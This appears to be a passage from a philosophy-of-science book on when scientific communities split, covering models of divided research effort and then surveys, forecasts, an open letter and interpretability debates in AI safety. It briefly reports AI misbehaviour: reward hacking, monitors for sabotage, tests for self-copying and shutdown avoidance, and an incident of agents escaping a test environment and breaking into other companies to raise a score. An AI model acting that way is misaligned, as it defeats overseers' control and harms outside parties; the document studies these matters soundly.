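The historical cases don't show that splits after conclusive evidence are rare. Historians and philosophers write about long, bitter or surprising disputes because they know how those disputes ended, and often because a case suits an argument. The Newtonian case is well known in scientonomy because it illustrates a theorem, and the ulcer case is famous because the outsiders won.

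Such choices can badly distort the proportions. Suppose there have been 100 splits, 80 after inconclusive assessments and 20 after conclusive ones. Resistance to strong evidence makes a good story, so historians write up half of the 20 but only one in twenty of the 80. Readers will then find ten splits after conclusive assessments and four after inconclusive ones, and conclude that 71 per cent of splits follow conclusive assessments, when the true figure is 20 per cent. The bias could also favour inconclusive cases, if historians find it easier to sympathise with both sides when the evidence was unclear.

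The cases would be too few to show what proportion of splits follow a conclusive assessment, even if they had been drawn at random. If one split in a random sample of four had followed such an assessment, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true proportion would run from about 1 per cent to 81 per cent.

Even an accurate figure of this kind would differ from the false-alarm rate, which is the proportion of conclusive assessments that end in a split. Calculating that rate requires a count of the conclusive assessments that ended without a split, and historians have not written about most of these. Few people write books about a theory that clearly failed and that everyone then ignored, or about one that passed and entered the textbooks a year later.

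A systematic sample would have to start from a list that does not depend on how the disputes ended, such as every new theory discussed in the main journals of a field during a given period. The researchers would draw theories from the list at random, including forgotten ones. For each theory, one team would use textbooks, lectures and surveys to establish whether the community had split, with a rule fixed in advance for how large the minority must be and how long the division must last. A second team would judge the evidence from documents dated before the outcome, without knowing what the community decided. A theory as famous as continental drift would therefore be a poor choice.

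The second team would have to record separately whether the theory clearly met the standards of the time and how strongly the evidence favoured it. Palmer's study would get a different result on each. Several people should judge each case independently, because an error rate based on their judgements will be unreliable if they often disagree about whether an assessment was conclusive.

The sample would also have to be large. If the true false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, estimating it to within about three percentage points requires about 200 conclusive assessments. If the hit rate is 60 per cent, estimating it to within ten points requires about 92 inconclusive ones. If only one assessment in ten is inconclusive, the researchers would have to examine about 920 theories to find those 92.

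## Dividing the work without dividing over the theory

Historians who compiled such a sample could more easily learn what researchers worked on than which theories they accepted, because grants and papers record projects. But researchers who agree about the evidence and accept the same theory may still work on rival approaches.

### Why a community should hedge its bets

The philosopher Philip Kitcher, in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), imagines that just before noon on 23 April 1787 the evidence supported the phlogiston theory to degree 0.51 and the new chemistry to degree 0.49, and that at noon an experiment reversed the figures. If every chemist worked on the better-supported theory, they would all abandon phlogiston as soon as they heard the news. Kitcher thinks that anyone who wanted the chemists to find the truth would object to this, since two theories with such similar support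 both deserve some work.

In another of his examples, chemists want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or guess at the structure by building models. Everyone agrees that a chemist working alone has a better chance with X-rays, so everyone uses X-rays. If model building is the only method that works, they never find the structure.

According to Kitcher, someone who only wants true beliefs for herself has little reason to develop a theory she thinks is probably false. She has a reason if she belongs to a group, wants the group to find the truth, and knows that enough of her colleagues are already working on the other theory. He therefore thinks it is too simple to say only that belief and pursuit follow different rules.

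### Ten researchers who agree

Suppose ten researchers are trying to solve a problem by approach A or approach B. Exactly one approach is right, and all ten agree there is an 80 per cent chance that it is A. If an approach is right, a team of n people using it solves the problem with probability n/(n + 2). One person would succeed a third of the time, three people 60 per cent of the time, and ten people 83 per cent.

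If all ten work on A, they succeed with probability 0.8 × 10/12 = 0.67. If seven work on A and three on B, the probability is 0.8 × 7/9 + 0.2 × 3/5 = 0.74. The table also gives each person's chance of winning a prize for the solution, assuming the successful team awards it to a random member.

| On A | On B | Chance that the community succeeds | Prize chance for each person on A | Prize chance for each person on B |
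|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.067 | – |
| 9 | 1 | 0.721 | 0.073 | 0.067 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.740 | 0.080 | 0.050 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.742 | 0.089 | 0.040 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.733 | 0.100 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.714 | 0.114 | 0.029 |

Seven to three is the best division. An observer who counted projects would think the group was divided in opinion, although its members agree about both approaches.

Stronger evidence for A would not necessarily remove the division, especially in a large community. If a hundred researchers were all 99 per cent sure of A, the best arrangement would still put seven or eight of them on B. The ninety-third person on A adds almost nothing, while the first few people on B guard against the small chance that A is wrong.

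The argument depends on how quickly extra people stop being useful. In one version of Kitcher's model, n workers succeed with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited workers and k measures how fast effort pays off. If two methods cannot both succeed, a community of N people should divide when

ln(p₁ / p₂) < kN

Suppose p is 0.6 for the better method and 0.2 for the other, so the left side is ln 3, or about 1.1. With ten workers and a k of 0.3, the right side is 3, and the best division puts about seven workers on the better method and three on the other. If k is 0.1, the right side is 1, and all ten should use the better method because it would still have too few people even then.

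### How credit steers people

Nobody in the example has to think B is the better approach, but three people have to be willing to work on it. Kitcher suggests that they might do so out of ambition. If a crowded approach offers each person a small share of the credit, some will prefer a less promising approach with fewer competitors. He shows that under some conditions a community of prize seekers divides its work almost ideally.

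His rule that everyone on a team has an equal chance of the prize works less well for these ten researchers. With seven people on A and three on B, each person on B has a 0.040 chance of the prize and could double it by moving to A. People keep leaving B until only one remains, who would do equally well on either approach, so the community ends up with either nine or all ten people on A. This happens because a newcomer to A adds little to the team's chance of success and mostly takes a share from people already there.

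The philosopher Michael Strevens considered a scheme, which he calls Marge, that rewards researchers according to how much each adds to their project's chance of success. A split of seven people on A and three on B is stable under this scheme. The third person on B adds 0.020 to the community's chance of success but would add only 0.018 as the eighth person on A. The seventh person on A adds 0.022 but would add only 0.013 by moving to B.

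Scientists give most of the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defends this priority rule as a way of allocating people among research programmes. The rule suits science because a second discovery of the same thing usually brings society little extra benefit. Suppose two battery designs have independent chances of 0.6 and 0.2 of working, and each is equally likely to come first if both work. The stronger design is three times as likely to work, but its developers are nearly four times as likely to get the credit (0.54 against 0.14). The priority rule therefore draws people towards the stronger design, while still leaving some reward for work on the other.

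The desire for credit can divide researchers in a way that looks like a close vote. In Kitcher's model of theory choice, scientists want posterity to remember them as early champions of the theory that wins. If both theories have enough workers, scientists divide between them in proportion to the probability that everyone assigns to each. A hundred researchers who all gave the crack theory a probability of 0.55 would divide 55 to 45. An observer who treated this as a vote of independent experts, each right 60 per cent of the time, would calculate odds of 58 to 1 for the crack theory, although every researcher puts them at 11 to 9. Public statements could also mislead her, since someone who wants credit as a champion has a reason to sound convinced.

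These models assume that researchers know a great deal about one another. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 researchers choosing between two projects with the same reward and the same maximum chance of success, one of which needed more people. They used the Marge scheme and varied how many colleagues each researcher could see. When each could see less than about 37 per cent of the others, most chose the easier project, although the best division had most people on the harder one. Below about 13 per cent, nobody worked on the harder project. Researchers could not see how crowded the easier project was, so they overestimated what they would add to it.

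Muldoon and Weisberg also let researchers differ in how hard they thought each project was. With the widest range of opinions they tried for these two projects, about 7 per cent of researchers ended up on the wrong one. Their results limit what an observer can infer from unity as well as from division, since a whole field may work on one approach only because its members do not know what their colleagues are doing.

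Strevens himself, in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), examines how the priority rule can put far too many people on one programme. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) raises the separate problem that the rule discourages scientists from repeating each other's work. If first results often fail to replicate, rewarding scientists for being first may divide them efficiently among projects but still leave the community with unreliable findings.

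### Diversity that lasts long enough

The researchers in Kitcher's model know how promising each approach is. Zollman simulated communities that have to find out by trying. His simulations are the same kind as the models of distrust, but with both success rates unknown. His researchers always use whichever method they currently think better, so a few unlucky results can again lead everyone to give up the better one for good. A community is less likely to settle too early if it has what Zollman calls transient diversity, meaning that some of its members keep using each method for a while.

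He found two ways to maintain it. One is to let people see only some of their colleagues' results, so that an unlucky run does not discourage everyone at once. The other is for people to start with firm opinions. Suppose two researchers both expect a method to work half the time, but one holds this opinion as firmly as if she had seen 4 trials and the other as if he had seen 100. After 8 successes in 12 new trials, her estimate rises to 0.63 and his only to 0.52. The second researcher would also take longer to give up a good method after a bad run.

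Zollman found that the two remedies work badly together. When researchers had very firm opinions and saw few results, many communities still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. He concluded that diversity is useful only if it eventually ends.

Restricting communication helps only in the narrow range of conditions that Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor identified in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) describes later models in which communities stay diverse by other means, and then do better with full communication. In one, by Kummerfeld and Zollman, researchers occasionally try the method they think is worse. In another, by Frey and Šešelja, they hesitate before leaving a theory they have been working on.

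The more general claim, that some temporary diversity helps, has more support. *Better than Best*, for instance, reports simulations in which people who copied any solution better than their own could outperform people who always copied the best one. But *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* points out that the mechanisms that produce diversity can also delay agreement on a successful theory.

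These models differ in how closely the number of people working on each method matches the number who prefer it. In Zollman's original version, people work only on the method they think is better, so if seven work on one method and three on the other, seven prefer the first and three the second. If people hesitate before changing projects, the numbers reflect what they thought some time ago. If they sometimes try the method they think is worse, the numbers overstate how many favour that method.

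### Dissent as the normal state of inquiry

Zollman treats diversity as a stage on the way to agreement. Solomon, in *Social Empiricism*, regards dissent as the normal state of inquiry and denies that science should aim at consensus. She uses "dissent" for disagreement of any size, including dissensus. She thinks dissent is appropriate when each theory has empirical successes that its rivals lack, as with continental drift, and scientists spread their effort in proportion to those successes. Other influences on their choices, such as ambition or loyalty, should not favour one side overall. Consensus is appropriate only when one theory has all the successes.

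If Solomon is right that dissent is normal, an observer may learn very little from a split. If fields divide after 70 per cent of inconclusive assessments and 60 per cent of conclusive ones, for example, the likelihood ratio of a split is less than 1.2. A split would be informative in a community that met Solomon's conditions for appropriate dissent. People there would divide only when each theory explained something that the others could not, so a split would show that the evidence was mixed. But to know that a community met the conditions, an observer would have to look at what each theory had explained, and that would already show her whether the evidence was mixed.

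Solomon and Kitcher can also disagree about who should work on what. If approach B had no successes of its own, Solomon's criteria would seem to give nobody a reason to stay on it, even though the ten researchers are more likely to solve their problem if three of them work on B.

### When projects do reveal beliefs

Many researchers work on an approach because they believe in it. They expect to succeed with it, and they may find it tedious to spend years on an idea they think is wrong. Working on an approach can also lead researchers to believe in it, because they learn its strengths in detail and have a personal stake in its success. The number of projects on each approach is therefore some evidence of what researchers believe.

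An observer who knew how often people work on theories they do not accept could use the division of work to estimate how many people accept each theory. Suppose 70 per cent of battery researchers who accept the crack theory work on cracks, as do 20 per cent of those who accept the film theory. If 30 out of 100 people work on cracks, the best estimate is that 20 accept the crack theory. Fourteen of those 20 would work on cracks, along with 16 of the 80 who accept the film theory, so most of the people working on cracks would accept the film theory. If only 20 people worked on cracks, the best estimate would be that nobody accepted the crack theory.

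Researchers can also divide their effort for reasons unrelated to belief or sensible hedging. Viola (2015) argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that institutions inside and outside science affect the division, as well as individual choices. Strevens notes that grant agencies sometimes pay people to enter areas with too few researchers, and that grants determine which junior posts exist. A battery researcher who has spent five years learning to photograph particles may keep studying cracks because switching to films would mean retraining. If a funder then pays for ten more microscopes, more people will study cracks even without new evidence.

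Counting people by project also assumes that each person works on only one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science*, Rueger showed in 1996 that risk-averse researchers may rationally divide their time between approaches. A project count would include such researchers on both sides.

### Questions that separate pursuit from acceptance

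An observer who wants to know whether a community has split has to ask its members about more than their current work:

- How probable do you think it is that each theory is right?
- Which theory, if any, would you give as the best available answer in a textbook, or take for granted when testing something else?
- Would you change projects if several colleagues joined yours?
- Which project would you choose if both had the same funding and you already had the skills for either?

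All ten researchers would answer the second question, about acceptance, in the same way. They would either all name A or all decline to name anything because 80 per cent is not enough for them. If the community had split, some would name A and others B.

The last two questions help explain the division of work. If two people moved from A to B, a researcher working on B only to hedge the group's bets would want to move to A, where she would now add more. One who believed in B would probably stay. A researcher who would leave B if the funding were equal is there for the money.

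The observer should collect the answers anonymously, because researchers may not want their funders to read that they doubt their own project. If the participants in a dispute are dead, a historian can look at their letters and at which theory they relied on in papers about other subjects.

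## Whether AI safety researchers are split in the required sense

AI safety researchers try to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many work on alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue what people actually want. Safety researchers disagree publicly about how great the danger is and what to do about it, and outsiders can take this to mean that the evidence is inconclusive. The theorem from scientonomy would support that conclusion only if these researchers form one community, judge theories by the same method and have finished assessing a particular theory.

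### The main disagreements

People often summarise their view of the danger as a p(doom), the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe such as human extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates by well-known experts. Yann LeCun is at 0 per cent, while Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award with him for work on neural networks, is at about 50 per cent. Paul Christiano, who once ran a language-model alignment team at OpenAI, is also at about 50 per cent. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy are close to 100 per cent. These numbers are only a rough guide to how hard each person thinks alignment is, because someone who thinks it very hard may still have a low p(doom) if she expects powerful AI to arrive slowly or governments to intervene.

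Researchers also disagree about whether developers can make current training methods safe step by step. Yudkowsky, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares in 2025, thinks nobody could control a superintelligence built with current methods. Others study faults in existing systems, such as reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward by cheating. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed such a research agenda with colleagues in 2016. Researchers can work on this agenda without believing it will be enough.

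AI ethics researchers study harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased hiring and lending decisions. Some, including Timnit Gebru, object that safety researchers draw money and attention away from these harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument. They contrast it with a complaint from the engineering side that many demands for justice or inclusivity are too vague to build into a system.

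Finally, people disagree about whether to slow AI development. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts when humanity should build artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided. One respondent thought it stupid for the United States to restrict AI when enemy nations were already overtaking the country. In July 2026, however, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter in favour of developing the means to slow down.

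### What surveys and co-authorship show

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He received 111 responses. About two thirds came from academics, 16 per cent from industry and 9 per cent from safety researchers.

Field found two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that anyone could turn off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe was overblown. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. Similar factions formed in simulations of distrust, but over unrelated questions, whereas Field's questions are connected because a system with no goals would have no reason to resist being turned off. His respondents' answers could therefore cluster even if they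 all trusted each other's evidence.

The clusters also overlap. Among respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Of his respondents, 63 per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The correlation could also arise because worried people read more about safety. Field gave each respondent one of four short passages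 to read, three of them warnings about technology, and found no clear effect on opinions, but a short passage is a weak test of how a thorough education in the subject would affect them.

The survey is better evidence of a gap between safety researchers and other AI experts than of divisions among safety researchers. Safety researchers' average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry. But every average Field reports for safety researchers is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from one Cambridge fellowship programme, which also funded the survey.

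Roytburg and Miller studied who works with whom in AI safety and ethics. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 609 of the 6,442 contained keywords from both fields. Among people who had written at least two of the selected papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same category.

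Part of that figure arises because the study classifies people by the papers they wrote. Two people who write a safety paper together both count as more safety-focused, so collaborators will tend to look alike. Also, 51 per cent of the repeat authors had some work in both fields, although a single stray keyword could put someone in this group.

Other results in the study point to a real but smaller gap. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were linked by a chain of at most five co-authorships, compared with 21.5 per cent when they assigned the labels at random. They also stress that a few well-connected people connect the two fields, since the top 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields. The figure was still 53 per cent with random labels, so most of this dependence comes from the structure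 of the network rather than the divide between safety and ethics.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions, ran something close to an experiment on why people disagree about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them.

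Eleven sceptics and eleven people who were concerned about AI took part in the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned group consisted of safety researchers and of generalist researchers who knew AI well. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued on an online forum and met in pairs by video, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

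The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

At the end, the median sceptic would still have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208 to reach the concerned group's median. The discussions may have caused little of even the small movement that occurred. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release that March. The study had no comparison group that made forecasts without debating.

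Participants were willing to change their minds. Leaving aside one who corrected a typing error, 15 of the 22 changed their forecasts, although four of these were sceptics who moved further from the other side. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, found that about 34 per cent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no shift and 41 per cent called the matter complicated. It is therefore normal for adversarial collaboration to persuade only a minority.

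The gap between the groups came partly from recruitment. The organisers chose sceptics who had put the risk of extinction below 1 per cent, and concerned people whom they expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10 per cent. They left out people with views in between, so the two groups cannot show whether opinion in general falls into two camps.

### What explained the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues tested several explanations for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides had failed to understand each other, since participants could summarise the opposing arguments well.

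Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, or questions whose answers would change people's minds, and mostly considered questions that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

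Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how much the better questions could move people by describing a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 per cent. She thinks an alarming answer is 20 per cent likely. That answer would raise her estimate to 3.4 per cent, and a reassuring one would lower it to 0.4 per cent. For her, the alarming answer would be evidence of about 3.5 to 1 in favour of catastrophe, but her estimate would still be far below the concerned group's.

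The concerned participants would have learned most from results about alignment research, whereas the sceptics would have learned most from demonstrations that AI systems seek power or from the development of lethal technologies. Each group would also have learned a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence, though conformity could also explain it.

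Expectations about the distant future explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought powerful AI had about a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The concerned group put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next thousand years at 40 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 30 per cent. These estimates are close partly because they cover a longer period, and partly because they count a severe fall in human well-being as well as extinction.

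These forecasts rested on different starting assumptions. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the history of other species, many of which died out after humans arrived. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas sceptics wanted to see the danger demonstrated. The mechanisms from the earlier chapters that best fit these results are different starting credences and different standards of evidence.

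### The panels of 2026

The institute now surveys a larger group of AI experts and superforecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement among them, and about half from uncertainty within each expert's own forecasts. So even if every expert had adopted the same average view, they would still have been far from certain.

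Experts and superforecasters now agree closely on some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which both groups gave a median probability of 80 per cent that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, meaning AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If this happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The groups' forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 had also moved closer over nine months, with the difference between their averages falling from 0.36 to 0.17 on a ten-point scale on which electricity ranks at 8.

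People can agree about when AI will become powerful and still disagree about whether it will be catastrophic. In 2023, the sceptics and the concerned group already agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century, but their median estimates of the risk of catastrophe were far apart.

The next survey, which ended on 10 June, asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Suppose two experts accept both figures, but one thinks rapid progress is 20 per cent likely and the other 80 per cent. Ignoring intermediate speeds, the first should put the overall risk at 3.6 per cent and the second at 8.4 per cent.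 This difference would come entirely from their disagreement about the speed of progress.

### Testing the premises one by one

Safety and ethics researchers have probably never formed one community in the theorem's sense. Roytburg and Miller describe how AI safety grew out of the work of Yudkowsky and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, while AI ethics drew on critical theory and social studies of technology. Like the two battery laboratories with different standards, the two fields did not start with a shared set of accepted theories. The sceptics and concerned participants of 2023 were not one research community either, since most of the sceptics were generalist forecasters. The people who publish on alignment and referee one another's papers are a better candidate, but they too can disagree widely. The final forecasts in the concerned group, which included several such people, ran from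 2.4 to 55 per cent.

Researchers also lack a shared method for answering the largest questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that there is no standard way to calculate a p(doom), so each estimate depends on a person's own judgement about timelines, alignment, governance and possible failures. People may also be answering different questions. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* illustrates this with a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. Someone who reports how strongly the known facts support rolling a star would say 1/6, but someone who reports how far those facts allow for one would say 4/6. Two researchers with identical knowledge of AI could likewise give very different numbers.

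No one has completed an assessment of long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute has checked the early predictions from a tournament it held in 2022, in which the median expert gave a 3 per cent chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* concludes that accuracy on short-term questions has so far provided only limited evidence about whose long-term forecasts to trust. The next set of questions resolves in 2030.

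The theorem also concerns theories, and much of the disagreement is about something else.

| Disputed claim | What kind of claim it is | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Current training methods cannot produce a superintelligence that people can control | Theory | Experiments on existing systems, but only partly, because nobody has built a superintelligence |
| AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Forecast | The passage of time |
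| Present harms deserve more attention than catastrophic risk | Partly a forecast, partly a value | Better forecasts could narrow the dispute, but not decide how to weigh harm to people now against harm to people later |
| Governments should prepare to slow AI development | Plan | Agreement on its costs and benefits, and on who should bear them |

Only the first of these is clearly a theory, and no accepted theory of how hard alignment is corresponds to the film theory in the battery laboratory. A researcher who says that alignment is very hard is therefore not asking colleagues to give up an established answer, so the law of inertia does not apply and the derivation cannot start. The evidence about long-run risk may still be weak, but an observer has to judge it directly, for example by asking what experiments on today's systems can reveal about much more capable ones.

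### Narrow claims that fit better

The premises are more plausible for claims that researchers can test on existing systems. Suppose researchers in an area accept that no monitor catches more than 80 per cent of a model's attempts to sabotage its work, and a team then proposes that a certain kind of monitoring catches at least 95 per cent. The researchers attend the same conferences, can run one another's code, and have agreed in advance on a set of test cases and a required score. The assessment is complete when several laboratories have run the test. If the researchers then divided into lasting camps, the theorem would imply that it was unclear whether the monitor had met the agreed standard.

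Forecasters have shown that people with different views of AI can agree on a test beforehand. In the survey of April and May 2026, panellists predicted the length of the longest software task that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. They agreed to go by METR's published measurements, which people can accept whatever they think about existential risk. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

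A critic could fairly object to using forecasting panels as examples, because agreeing on how to score a prediction is different from sharing a method for accepting theories. Two panellists may accept METR's figure but disagree completely about what it implies for the speed of future progress. The premises can therefore be true of the measurement without being true of the conclusion people draw from it. The same problem can arise within technical research, as in the dispute over whether interpretability methods reveal how a model works.

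### The open letter of July 2026

Agreement among people who otherwise disagree can be good evidence, as in Dellsén's argument about neighbouring theories. A possible example is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signers on the first day, all from companies that build the most advanced AI models. By 2 August, the programmer Willison (2026) reported 1,324. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

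MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports that the signers want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) says the tools are for slowing down if it ever becomes necessary. The signers did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

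It is reasonable to take the letter seriously because its signers work for competing companies, know things about unreleased systems that outsiders do not, and could lose money if development slowed. Their companies also disagree about other policies. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign another letter that summer, which supported models that anyone may download and modify. If people in AI companies copied one another, one might expect them to agree about that letter too.

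Dellsén's argument works only if disagreement on related questions is more likely when the shared view is justified than when it is not. People who write open letters usually want many signatures, so they leave out whatever would divide their supporters. A broad letter will therefore attract people who disagree about other things, whether or not its request is justified. If 90 per cent of letters with a justified request and 85 per cent of letters with an unjustified one attract such people, their disagreement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06 in favour of the request being justified.

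The signers also selected themselves. If 20,000 people were eligible, 1,324 signatures would be less than 7 per cent of them. The organisers could have collected every signature even if 60 per cent of those eligible opposed the request. Employees who disagreed had no equivalent place to sign, and some who agreed may not have signed for fear of their managers.

At some companies, the pressure may instead have been to sign. Amodei signed, which showed Anthropic's employees that signing was safe and perhaps welcome. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as supporting the letter's aim and saying that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future". SiliconANGLE names six companies whose employees signed. In the extreme case where everyone followed their company's leaders, the signatures would amount to six judgements. If each judgement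 had a 60 per cent chance of being right, together they would support the request by about 11 to 1, before allowing for companies whose leaders disagreed.

Even those six judgements would not have been independent, because the leaders had just witnessed the same event. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said he had felt this breach "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause training. The breach is evidence about what AI systems can do, so an observer who has already taken it into account should not count the signatures of people reacting to it as further evidence of the same danger.

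People with very different views of the risk could also make this request. One participant in the 2023 collaboration thought that a 1 per cent chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance, because both were far too high. Someone who believed this could sign the same letter as a colleague whose p(doom) was 50 per cent. The letter is therefore better evidence that many people inside AI companies want the ability to slow down than that they agree about how dangerous AI is or how hard it will be to align.

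## A worked example from interpretability research

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside an AI model to find out how it works. They disagree in public about whether this can give reliable assurance that a model is safe. Their dispute comes closer to the theorem's conditions than most arguments about AI safety because many of the participants seem to belong to one research community. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and several smaller organisations wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) together, and people at rival companies comment on each other's drafts.

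The dispute is over at least four claims: that the tools find real structure in models, that they work better than simpler methods, that they can certify a model as safe, and that the research deserves its funding. A person can accept some and reject others.

### How researchers look inside a model

A language model turns each word it reads into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list layer by layer before predicting the next word. Researchers once hoped that each artificial neuron would stand for one concept. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei explains that a few did, but most responded to many unrelated words and ideas, because models learn more concepts than they have neurons.

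A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network meant to separate the concepts mixed together in a model's activations. It rewrites each list of activations as a combination of features from a much larger set, with only a few features switched on at a time. Its training penalises errors in rebuilding the original activations and the number of features used. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, but work out what each feature means from the passages that switch it on. Anthropic found over 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and by amplifying one of them it made a version that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts.

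A linear probe is simpler than an SAE. A researcher collects examples with and without some property, such as requests that are harmful and requests that aren't, and a computer finds a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for one group and low for the other. A steering vector is a similar pattern of activations that researchers add or subtract to change what the model does. Both methods require someone to know in advance what to look for, whereas an SAE may find something unexpected.

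### The positions in 2025

Amodei hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models. He said he would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching that point within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He also admitted that a gap remained between the theory and its practical value.

A month earlier, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes on a safety task. They stopped giving priority to basic SAE research but did not call SAEs useless.

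In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue against the wider project of explaining a model neuron by neuron and circuit by circuit. They compare models to the weather, which nobody predicts by tracking individual molecules. They argue that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp cannot capture a model that takes up terabytes, and that it would leave out the unusual cases where danger often arises. They favour a different way of looking inside models, representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop and which studies patterns of activity across many neurons.

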